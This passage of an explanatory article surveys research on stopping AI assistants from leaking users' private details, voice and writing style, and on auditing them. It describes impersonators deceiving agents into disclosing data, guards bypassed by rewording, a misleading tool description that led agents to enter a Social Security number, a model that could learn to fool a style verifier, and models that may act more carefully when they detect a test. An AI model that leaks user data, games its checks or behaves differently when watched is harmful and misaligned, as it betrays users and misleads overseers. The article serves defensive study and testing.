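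$$R = \frac{\text{required details included}}{\text{all required details}} - \frac{\text{restricted details included}}{\text{all restricted details}}$$

An answer that includes three of four required details and one of two restricted ones scores 0.25. Sharing everything or nothing scores 0, so the model can gain only by distinguishing required details from restricted ones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work, reports that the share of answers with every required detail and no restricted one rose for all six small open models tested. It rose from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B and from 37.5% to 50.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. There were only 73 test tasks, and GPT-4 wrote both the test and training tasks.

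PrivacyLens was a harder test, with longer documents and tools that the models hadn't seen in training. According to Microsoft, training reduced leakage from 47.9% to 31.1% for Mistral-7B and from just over 50% to about 34% for two Qwen models, with little change in helpfulness. Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve, with leakage of 18.2% before training and 18.5% after. Prompting Mistral to reason about each detail, instead of training it, cut leakage slightly more, to 28.8%, but lowered its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3, so the main advantage of training was that it reduced leaks while keeping the model helpful.

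Lan and colleagues' software looked for restricted details by matching keywords, so a model could escape the penalty by rewording them. Tamber and colleagues instead had 599 people compare pairs of replies to invented requests, mark what each reply leaked or left out, and explain which they preferred. During training, they gave these comments to a frozen copy of the model, which then compared new replies to the same request. They also tried a separate reward model, trained on people's preferences and leak labels but not on their omission labels. The results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B depended heavily on the choice of reward.

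| Reward used in training | Leaked something | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Keyword matching, as in Lan and colleagues | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model without omission labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Model that reads people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Keyword matching and the reward model both reduced leaks partly by teaching the model to withhold more of the information the task needed. The researchers also penalized very short replies when using their own two rewards, to stop the model from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing.

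The best version also improved on two outside benchmarks, but it still failed on two-thirds of replies in its own test. GPT-5.5 got 63.2% right with an ordinary prompt and none of this training. A builder who can choose the model may therefore gain more from using a stronger one than from training a small one. No model trained in these experiments had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the same training would improve a leading model.

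Training can't account for every user's preferences either. Two annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether a reply leaked something. A model trained on their judgments learns roughly what most people expect, so Maria's exceptions still belong on her disclosure list.

*It Takes Two* trains a model using the model's own explanations of why each detail does or doesn't belong in a reply, rather than a single score for the whole reply. One copy of the model is given the reasons for sharing and another the reasons for withholding, and training moves the model toward wording to which both copies assign high probability. For Qwen3-4B, the share of replies that included everything needed and nothing restricted rose from 26% to 57%, while Lan and colleagues' method reached only 27% on the same model. On PrivacyLens, leakage fell from 41% to 32%.

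The same method may help with details that accumulate over many errands. On a benchmark where the agent's memory of the user grows over time, a related Qwen model had improperly revealed about 26% of personal attributes at least once after 48 tasks. Training with Lan and colleagues' reward lowered that to about 21%, and the two-copy method kept it below 5%. This is encouraging for cases like Maria's five errands at the department store, although no counterparty in the benchmark was trying to collect the details.

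### A penalty for sounding like the user

None of these experiments penalized a model for revealing how the user writes or sounds, and no published work seems to train an agent to avoid revealing either. The closest work disguises text that a person has already written. *TAROT* (2024) trained a small model to rewrite text, rewarding it for hiding the author's identity and preserving the content. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) addresses the related problem of generating text that resists attempts to identify its author.

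*Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that simply asking a model to disguise an author's style made authorship much harder to verify for some people but only slightly harder for others. An average success rate could therefore hide how little protection some users get. Tailoring the request to each author's habits made the results more even.

An authorship verifier could supply a style penalty for agents. This is a proposal, not a tested method. The penalty's scale could come from Gupta and Ishihara's average distances, about 0.20 for reviews by the same person and 0.37 for reviews by different people. If $d$ is the distance between the assistant's messages and the user's own writing, the penalty could be

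$$P = 0.5 \times \frac{0.37 - d}{0.37 - 0.20}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.5. Messages as far from Maria's style as an average stranger's would cost nothing. At a distance of 0.30 the penalty would be about 0.21, so an otherwise perfect errand would score 0.79. At 0.23 it would score 0.59. The weight of 0.5 is arbitrary, and a builder would have to measure new distances for emails.

The penalty should stop once the model's writing is as different from Maria's as an average stranger's is. Otherwise the model would keep earning rewards for writing less and less like her, and its prose could become very strange. The penalty should apply only to messages to people who don't already have much of her writing, and the verifier should score several messages together.

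Withholding Maria's writing samples from the model is still the better protection. The penalty would mainly address style that the model picks up from her instructions. Training should include many consenting writers with different habits, so that the model learns to ignore any user's phrasing. Only the scoring software needs these writers' samples.

The most likely failure is that the model learns to fool one verifier. It might add unusual punctuation that changes the verifier's measurements while keeping Maria's favorite phrases, which her colleagues would still recognize. Alperin and colleagues' attacks on a single verifier suggest this wouldn't be difficult.

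To check for this, the builder can score the messages with a different kind of verifier that wasn't used in training. If the first verifier measures style with a neural network, the second could look for repeated runs of characters. Suppose the first attributed 60% of message batches to the user before training and 5% afterward, while the second verifier's figure fell only from 55% to 50%. The model would have learned to fool the first verifier and hidden very little of the user's style. The builder shouldn't use the second verifier to choose between versions of the model, because repeated selection would gradually favor versions that fool it too.

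Developers rarely need to train an agent not to copy a user's voice, because the calling software can choose a stock voice. A model that generates speech directly might start to sound like a user who speaks to it. Developers could then add a similar penalty based on speaker verification, which would also require a second verifier.

### Training on successful attacks

Most of these experiments used ordinary requests, not attempts to deceive the agent. Tamber and colleagues warn that their trained agents may still fail under adversarial prompts, and *It Takes Two* leaves such attacks for future work.

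Wen and colleagues tested their method under attack. They left the agent unchanged and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to advise it. Whenever the agent receives something new, such as an email, the small model uses the conversation to generate instructions on what the agent may share and what it should decline. The method suits developers who use a commercial model they can't retrain.

The training material came from attacks that had worked. The researchers used Zhang and Yang's automated search to find successful deceptions in 15 scenarios. They cut each conversation off just before the advice that had failed to prevent the first leak, had the adviser write new advice, and let the agent act once more. The reward combined withholding private details with sharing appropriate ones:

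$$\text{score} = \frac{2 n_s}{n_s + n_u + N_s}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of appropriate details the agent shared, $n_u$ is the number of private details it leaked, and $N_s$ is the number it should have shared. If the agent should share two details, and it shares both but also leaks one private detail, it scores 0.8. An agent that refuses everything scores 0.

Rewarding the combined score from the start worked poorly. The researchers got better results by rewarding only privacy for 400 training steps and then the combined score for 200 more.

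They compared the adviser with a system prompt that another model had improved using failed conversations, and with a trained guard that could only allow or block a message. After training, they ran a new search for attacks against each defense.

| Defense, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent | Private details withheld, 100 new scenarios | Appropriate details shared, 100 new scenarios | Private details withheld after new attacks, 15 training scenarios |
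|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% | 8.8% |
| Improved prompt | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained guard | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% |
| Trained adviser | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% |

The improved prompt worked well until the attacker switched to tactics that got around its rules, which had accumulated in response to earlier attacks. Small changes to a request also got past the guard, such as asking for an event's title instead of its details. When the guard blocked a message that mixed private and appropriate details, the agent often kept resending it and eventually gave up.

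The adviser held up best against the new attacks, but a fifth of the private details still leaked. An impersonator could keep searching for new attacks, so a builder would need to keep repeating the attacks and training, and even then the latest result wouldn't be a guarantee.

Repeating a request can expose personal details even without a clever attack. Cheng and colleagues generated ten replies to each request. In one arrangement of their trained models, only 4.2% of replies leaked something, but for 27.3% of requests, at least one of the ten replies did. A caller who hangs up and tries again may get a detail that the assistant withheld the first time.

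Outside controls can catch some of these failures. For example, if a trained assistant tries to overshare on five of 100 calls and a separate checker stops four of those attempts, one leak remains. At the same rate, an untrained assistant that tried on 50 calls would leak ten times. Real systems may do worse, because the checker could also miss a reworded fact that the trained assistant fails to withhold. The dissertation on Lan and colleagues' method proposes combining it with a minimizer like AirGapAgent's as future work.

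Software should enforce fixed limits, such as the ban on sharing one-time codes, no matter how well a trained model performs in tests. Training is more useful for decisions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an email about the boiler should mention that Maria has been unwell.

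## Testing what an agent gives away

The builder of Maria's assistant needs to know what it reveals to a dentist or a bicycle seller with its current model, tools and settings. Published results don't show this, because they measure how well a method worked on someone else's tasks. The builder can find out by running the whole assistant on several hundred errands for an invented user and counting what it reveals.

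### An invented user with a real voice

Suppose the auditor calls the invented user Dana and gives her a mailbox, a calendar, a shopping account and some medical records. These contain planted facts that appear nowhere else and are hard to guess, such as "Dana's sister keeps bees in Tromsø". A bicycle seller who mentions the bees must have heard about them from the assistant. "Dana has a sister" would be a poor choice, because a model could guess it. Dana's phone number can also differ by a digit between her calendar and her mailbox, so that the auditor can tell from the number on a form where the assistant found it.

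Software can invent Dana's personal details, but a person should supply her voice and writing. Emails written by a language model would resemble the assistant's own neutral prose, so a style score based on them would mean little. A consenting volunteer can provide some recorded speech and a few hundred old emails, with the facts swapped for Dana's. The auditor withholds at least half of this material from the assistant to use as genuine samples for scoring. When the audit ends, the team deletes the recordings and any voice clone.

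The auditor also has to decide what each errand needs before running it, because afterward it is tempting to conclude that whatever the assistant shared was necessary. The auditor can use the rule from *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of what agents look up, which counts an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Items that were merely useful for confirmation or context counted as unnecessary. The researchers decided which items were necessary before running any model.

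### Ordinary errands and probing ones

Running 60 different errands five times each gives 300 runs. In half of the runs, the counterparty behaves normally. In the other half it probes, for example by asking for a date of birth it doesn't need, guessing a wrong surname and waiting for a correction, or claiming that Dana has already agreed. Some errands should form a series with one company, like Maria's five at the department store. In a few errands, the volunteer should take over the call, because that is when the counterparty hears a real voice.

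If each counterparty follows a fixed plan, the auditor can compare one version of the assistant with the next. But this test will understate what a patient impersonator could extract, because the simulated attackers in earlier experiments kept changing their approach until something worked. A second round with an adaptive attacker would show the assistant giving away more.

The auditor should recruit people to play the receptionists and sellers. Calling real dental practices about an imaginary patient would waste their time and leave false records in their files, and recording those calls without consent is illegal in some places.

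### Capturing every copy

The auditor needs the form entries, the commands the assistant sent to its tools, what the tools returned, and the assistant's stored notes and logs, as well as the finished email or call recording. Call audio should keep each speaker on a separate track so that the receptionist's voice doesn't affect the voice score.

A test that checks only the submitted form would miss a date of birth that the agent typed and then deleted. The ten imitation Android apps built for *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) log every edit to a form box, even if the agent never submits the form.

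Different agent software also produces different records. In AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues converted events from several kinds of software into one log format with seven channels, so the same scoring works on all of them.

### Four scores

| What the audit scores | Where the auditor looks | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts disclosed | Calls, messages, forms, commands to outside tools | Share of runs that revealed a fact the disclosure list rules out |
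| Facts fetched without need | Results returned by tools | Share of runs in which the assistant opened a fact the errand didn't require |
| Voice | The assistant's side of each call | Similarity to the volunteer's held-back speech |
| Style | Messages, several at a time | Distance from the volunteer's held-back emails |

The first two scores need a count of finished errands beside them, because an assistant that does nothing leaks nothing.

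Speaker-verification software can supply the voice score. Because each verifier has its own range, researchers have to compare a score with those for genuine recordings of the same speaker, as *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) points out. One way is to put every score on a common scale:

$$v = \frac{s - s_{\text{strangers}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{strangers}}}$$

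Here $s$ is the average similarity between the assistant's voice and the volunteer's, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average for two recordings of the volunteer, and $s_{\text{strangers}}$ is the average for the volunteer and other people. A result near 0 means the assistant sounds no more like the volunteer than a stranger does, and a result near 1 means the verifier can hardly distinguish the assistant's voice from the volunteer's.

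*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports an average similarity score of 0.66 for 100 pairs of recordings by the same speaker and 0.09 for 100 pairs by different speakers. If 0.09 is rescaled to 0 and 0.66 to 1, a clone that scores 0.55 gets 0.81, and a stock voice that scores 0.12 gets 0.05. The auditor has to measure both averages again with the audit's own verifier and phone line. The strangers used for the different-speaker average should share the volunteer's sex, language and rough age. Otherwise, almost any stock voice that shares those traits will look like a partial copy.

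The same scale works for style if the auditor replaces the similarities with style distances. For both voice and style, the auditor should also report how often the assistant's output passes as the volunteer's at a set threshold, because an average can hide a few very close matches.

If the assistant speaks in a clone, the auditor should also clone the recorded call and score that copy in the same way.

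Software may also rate voices as similar when people don't, or the reverse. *VIPBench* (2026) tests this for 100 speakers by checking whether the pairs of voices that listeners most often judge to be the same person are also the pairs a model rates as most similar. An auditor can run a small version of this test by playing clips to people who know the volunteer.

### What existing tests cover

Published tests already cover parts of this task. In *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), agents worked on private copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and the programming site GitLab, using chats and emails that mixed relevant and irrelevant details. *SPILLage*, which Roh and colleagues produced with the browser company Brave, used live shopping sites. In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) instead built a monitor that people can run alongside their own agents.

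| Test | Design | Main result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 246 tasks on copied websites, six models | Leaks in 10% to 46% of tasks | Lookups, dishonest counterparties |
| Roh and colleagues | 180 tasks on live Amazon and eBay, three models | Oversharing in every setup | Other kinds of errand, sessions across several sites |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues | 1,182 cases with invented records, ten models | Needless lookups in 7% to 52% of cases | Deception, live systems |
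| Tang and colleagues | 300 tasks in ten imitation apps, five models | 22% to 48% of tasks finished with acceptable privacy | Calls, messages, users who say no |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two requests involving a Social Security number, four agents | One agent refused throughout | Leaks that its detector misses |

Whether an agent leaks private information depends heavily on the task. In AgentDAM, at least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An audit made up mostly of short bookings would therefore understate the risk of a leak when an assistant writes to a landlord.

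SPILLage also covers leaks through clicks and scrolling, which a search through typed text would miss. If an agent shopping for glucose test strips clicks a filter for recently divorced people, the click reveals the user's divorce to the website even though the agent typed nothing. On Amazon, agents that used GPT-4o and a program called Browser-Use revealed irrelevant details 905 times by clicking or scrolling and 182 times by typing. SPILLage concludes that agents reveal about five times as much through such actions as through text, but on eBay the same agents revealed irrelevant details only 28 times by clicking or scrolling and 58 times by typing. These totals include repeated disclosures and details as harmless as a preference for Bluetooth, so they measure frequency better than harm.

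PrivacyPeek shows why an audit should score lookups separately. In one case, the user asks for two laboratory results. The agent can request only those results or use the same tool to get the complete patient record, which also contains a national identity number and a home address. Claude Sonnet 4 fetched something unnecessary in 52% of cases, the highest rate of the ten models, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 7%, the lowest. But Sonnet completed 86% of its tasks, and Llama only 54%. Across the ten models, those that finished more tasks generally fetched unnecessary information more often.

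Tang and colleagues score success and privacy together. Their apps gave agents three opportunities to overreach: permission to use data the task didn't need, a marketing box that asked again for a phone number, and optional personal fields between required ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of tasks, but only 47.2% with a privacy score of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen 3.5 Plus completed 76.0% but did slightly better on the combined measure, at 47.6%. All five models had the most trouble with the optional fields, which they only had to leave empty.

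Asking a model what it would share takes much less work than running it on tasks, but it's a poor substitute. GPT-4o answered in 91.5% of AgentDAM's tasks that it shouldn't share the irrelevant details, but withheld them in only 63.8%. AgentDAM reports that such questions often make models look more private than they are, but its comparison table seems to list task-success scores where the privacy scores belong. With the privacy scores from its main results, the answers are off in both directions, since the two Llama models withheld the details slightly more often than their answers suggested.

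AudAgent is the only one of the five that an ordinary user could apply to an agent already in use. It turns a company's privacy policy into rules that software can check, watches the traffic between the agent, its model and outside tools, and can block data transfers. According to RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, it is meant to let people check agents themselves instead of relying on companies to police their own products. It added about half a second or less to a task.

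The policy is a weak standard, though. In the paper's demonstration, an agent looked up a friend, Bob, through a search service. Anthropic's policy allowed that, and AudAgent flagged the agent sending Bob's email address only because the user had added a rule against it. Maria's disclosure list could supply such rules. AudAgent is also designed for agents whose control software runs on the user's own device. When that software runs on a company's servers, only the company can capture most of the traffic.

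In Zheng and colleagues' test, all four agents refused to enter a Social Security number into a web search. When the researchers presented the search tool as one for saving files, the agents using Claude and Gemini entered the number, the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation first, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. Saving a user's own number at the user's request isn't obviously wrong, so the danger came from the tool's misleading description.

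A newer test, *PrivacyFlow* (2026), follows one user's agent through 986 sequences containing 5,873 tasks in mail, calendar, notes and social tools. It evaluates everything the agent sends out for privacy and usefulness. It more closely resembles long-term use than tests that start afresh each time.

None of these tests measures voice or writing style. Tests of style exist, but they measure how well an agent imitates a person rather than what it gives away. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "persona skills", files that summarize a person's past conversations so that any compatible agent can act like them. They scored agents on how often they used the person's typical expressions, with 0 set at the level of an agent that knew nothing about the person and 100 at the level of one that had the full profile. On communication style, GPT-5.4 scored between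 42 and 88, depending on how the researchers made the file.

Those agents were supposed to sound like a particular person, whereas an audit has to measure how much of a user's style escapes when the assistant is supposed to write neutrally. Xiang and colleagues' 50 users were also invented, and a model wrote their conversations. The study's scoring scale would still suit an audit, because it separates what the user's data adds from what the model would have written anyway.

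### When the material is already public

A builder may object that this effort protects very little because most people's voices and writing are already online. That is probably right for some users, since one more recording hardly matters if a stranger can already impersonate them.

An uplift test would show for whom the objection holds, by comparing an impersonator's success rates with and without the agent's output:

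$$U = p_{\text{public + agent}} - p_{\text{public}}$$

Researchers would recruit some volunteers who post a lot and some who hardly post. Each volunteer's assistant would run errands with recruited counterparties for a few weeks. One group of researchers, playing the impersonators, would get only what a search for the volunteer turns up. A second group would get that and whatever one counterparty had kept. Both groups would have the same time and software. They would try to pass as the volunteer to friends who had agreed to take part and to a mock help desk that checks identity. An ethics board should approve the plan, and nobody should touch a real account or ask for real money.

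This test is a proposal, and no published experiment seems to have made the comparison. The closest is the chat experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which the imitations' pass rate rose from 25% with 500 training examples to 35% with 4,000 and 44% with the full message history. All of that material was private, so the study can't show how well imitations trained only on public posts would have done.

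An uplift test can use several of that study's controls. Shi and colleagues mixed in chats with the real person, varied the order, and delayed the model's replies to match that person's typing speed. They also told participants after each chat whether they had guessed correctly. In an uplift test, that feedback should wait until the end, or the friends will get better at spotting fakes during the test.

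Suppose that, for volunteers with little online, impersonators succeed in 5 of 100 attempts with public material alone and in 20 of 100 with the agent's output added. The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 24. For frequent posters, suppose the figures are 40 and 42. The uplift is then only two points, but the interval runs from about −12 to 16, so this result wouldn't prove that the agent's output is harmless to them. Several attempts on the same volunteer also tend to have similar results, and accounting for that would widen both intervals.

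The difference should be largest for people who have never put their voice online, or whose public writing is all of one kind. For example, an impersonator can't learn much from a lawyer's published articles about how she emails her brother. The difference should be small for a podcaster's voice, but even a podcaster's dental appointment and broken boiler aren't usually public, and a fake assistant needs details like those. The researchers should test facts, voice and style separately, and include attempts to pose as the volunteer's assistant, because the "already public" objection may hold for a podcaster's voice but not for anything else the podcaster's assistant discloses.

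A third group of impersonators could work from an assistant that uses a stock voice and neutral style. Comparing their success with the second group's would show how much those defaults protect people, which a similarity score alone can't show.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that the assistant completes all 300 runs without a leak. If its true leak rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting the chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

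$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of test runs, when none of them leaked, gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's leak rate. Even a low rate matters over many errands. An agent that runs ten errands a week runs 520 a year, so at a 1% leak rate it would leak about five times a year on average, with a 99% chance of at least one leak.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible leak rate | Leaks a year at that rate | Chance of at least one |
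|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 30 | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 | 99% |
| 1,560 | 0.19% | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.5 | 40% |

The true rate may be much lower than these upper limits. But if a company tells Maria its assistant "never leaked in testing" after 300 runs, the assistant could still leak as often as once every ten weeks.

If the audit finds leaks, it should also report a range. Three leaks in 300 runs is a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.9% by Wilson's method. PrivacyPeek also uses this method, which suits small percentages.

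The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but 60 errands repeated five times aren't quite 300 independent runs. If the assistant handles a dentist's call well once, it will probably handle the four repeats well too. Repeating errands is still worthwhile because the same request can produce different replies, but new errands reveal more. The result also applies only to the mix of errands in the audit. If nobody tested an insurance claim, the result provides very little evidence of how the assistant would handle one.

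### Checking the model that marks the results

Reading 300 full records by hand is slow, so most tests use a language model as the judge. AgentDAM used GPT-4o, and SPILLage used the smaller GPT-4o mini. Tang and colleagues instead checked form entries with fixed rules. Fixed rules work when each fact has its own field, but a phone conversation can reveal a fact in many ways.

A judge that misses leaks makes the assistant look safer than it is. AudAgent's detector, which uses Microsoft's Presidio software, found 75% of the personal details in one set of 100 texts and 52% in another. If an audit's scoring caught only 52% of leaks, 300 apparently clean runs would be consistent with a true leak rate of 1.9%, or about ten leaks a year. Dana's planted facts make leaks easier to detect because the facts are known in advance, but the judge still has to recognize phrases like "the beekeeper in the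 family".

The auditor can measure how often the judge misses leaks by inserting known leaks, some of them reworded, into copies of clean transcripts. If the judge finds 45 of 50, it misses about one in ten, and the auditor should adjust the published leak rate for that. A few runs with a version of Dana who lacks the planted facts will show how often the judge reports leaks that didn't happen.

Clear instructions for the judge also help. In PrivacyPeek, the judge counted a refusal as a leak if it added a new detail, as in "I can't discuss her diabetes". It didn't count general remarks about a category, and people reviewed the ambiguous cases. The researchers also used one dated version of the judge so that an update couldn't change the scores. Auditors should avoid using a model to judge itself. Xiang and colleagues did this when they used GPT-5.4 as both a judge and one of the agents under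 test.

### Test errands and real ones

An assistant may behave differently with real people than it does in these tests. Tang and colleagues' simulated user approved every request for permission, so their tests can't show what an agent does after a refusal, and Maria would refuse some requests. AgentDAM's copied websites never change, and SPILLage cleared the browser between tasks, so neither test had the clutter of an account someone has used for years. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and take more care than usual, especially if the user is called "John Doe", as in Tang and colleagues' example of a fictional profile.

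Commercial products can also differ from the research agents in these tests. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* reports that in September 2025, researchers saw Perplexity's Comet browser copy a user's conversation history into another company's search box. Brave makes a competing browser, and one observation doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that the problem occurred in a product people were using.

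A builder can compare the audit with a random sample of real errands from users who agree to it. Real errands are harder to score because nobody planted the facts, so someone has to decide which details each errand needed. The review also exposes users' details to another reader, so the sample should be small. If the agent leaks details clearly more often in the sample than in the audit, the audit errands are too easy.

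### Repeating the audit

A new model can leak at the same rate as the old one but leak different things. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues compared models on the same tasks, the models' failures overlapped little, though those of models from the same company were more alike. A lower rate can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched unneeded data in 48% of PrivacyPeek's cases, down from 52% for Sonnet 4, but it completed 80% of tasks, down from 86%. With 1,182 cases, the margin of error on each fetching rate is about three points, so the improvement may be partly chance.

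Changing the software around a model can matter as much as changing the model. On eBay, GPT-4o revealed irrelevant details through clicks or scrolls 28 times with Browser-Use and 342 times with another program, AutoGen. When Roh and colleagues told an agent to avoid irrelevant information, its oversharing rate rose from 59% to 86%. They used only 13 invented shoppers, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but a builder who added this privacy instruction without testing it could have increased oversharing.

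Running AgentDAM once with Claude took about 36 hours and cost around $1,200, or nearly $5 a task. A builder may not want to pay that after every small edit. Fifty tasks are enough to notice a serious problem, and the full audit can wait for a new model, a new tool or a change in what the assistant may access. Repeating the short test monthly is sensible even when the builder has changed nothing, because companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name.

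### What to publish

A reader should be able to tell from a published result what the auditor tested and how much confidence it deserves. It should state:

- the model, tools, instructions and settings, with dates;
- the number of different errands, the number of runs, and how many the assistant finished;
- what each errand needed, and when the auditor decided that;
- how the probing counterparties behaved, and whether they could adapt;
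- leaks by type of fact and by channel, with 95% intervals, and needless lookups separately;
- voice and style scores, with the scores for genuine samples and for strangers;
- how many planted leaks the judge missed and how many false ones it reported;
- who paid for the audit, and whether the company chose the errands.

Abandoned runs belong in the report too, because an assistant may leak something before it gives up.

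The auditor should keep the volunteer's recordings and emails private, because they would help someone impersonate the volunteer. The exact wording of a successful pretext should also stay private, since it would help someone deceive other assistants. The auditor can describe the pretext in general terms and send the details to the company. Keeping some of the errands secret also helps. Once a company can train its assistant on every errand in the audit, a clean result no longer predicts what the assistant will tell people outside the audit, such as Maria's dentist.
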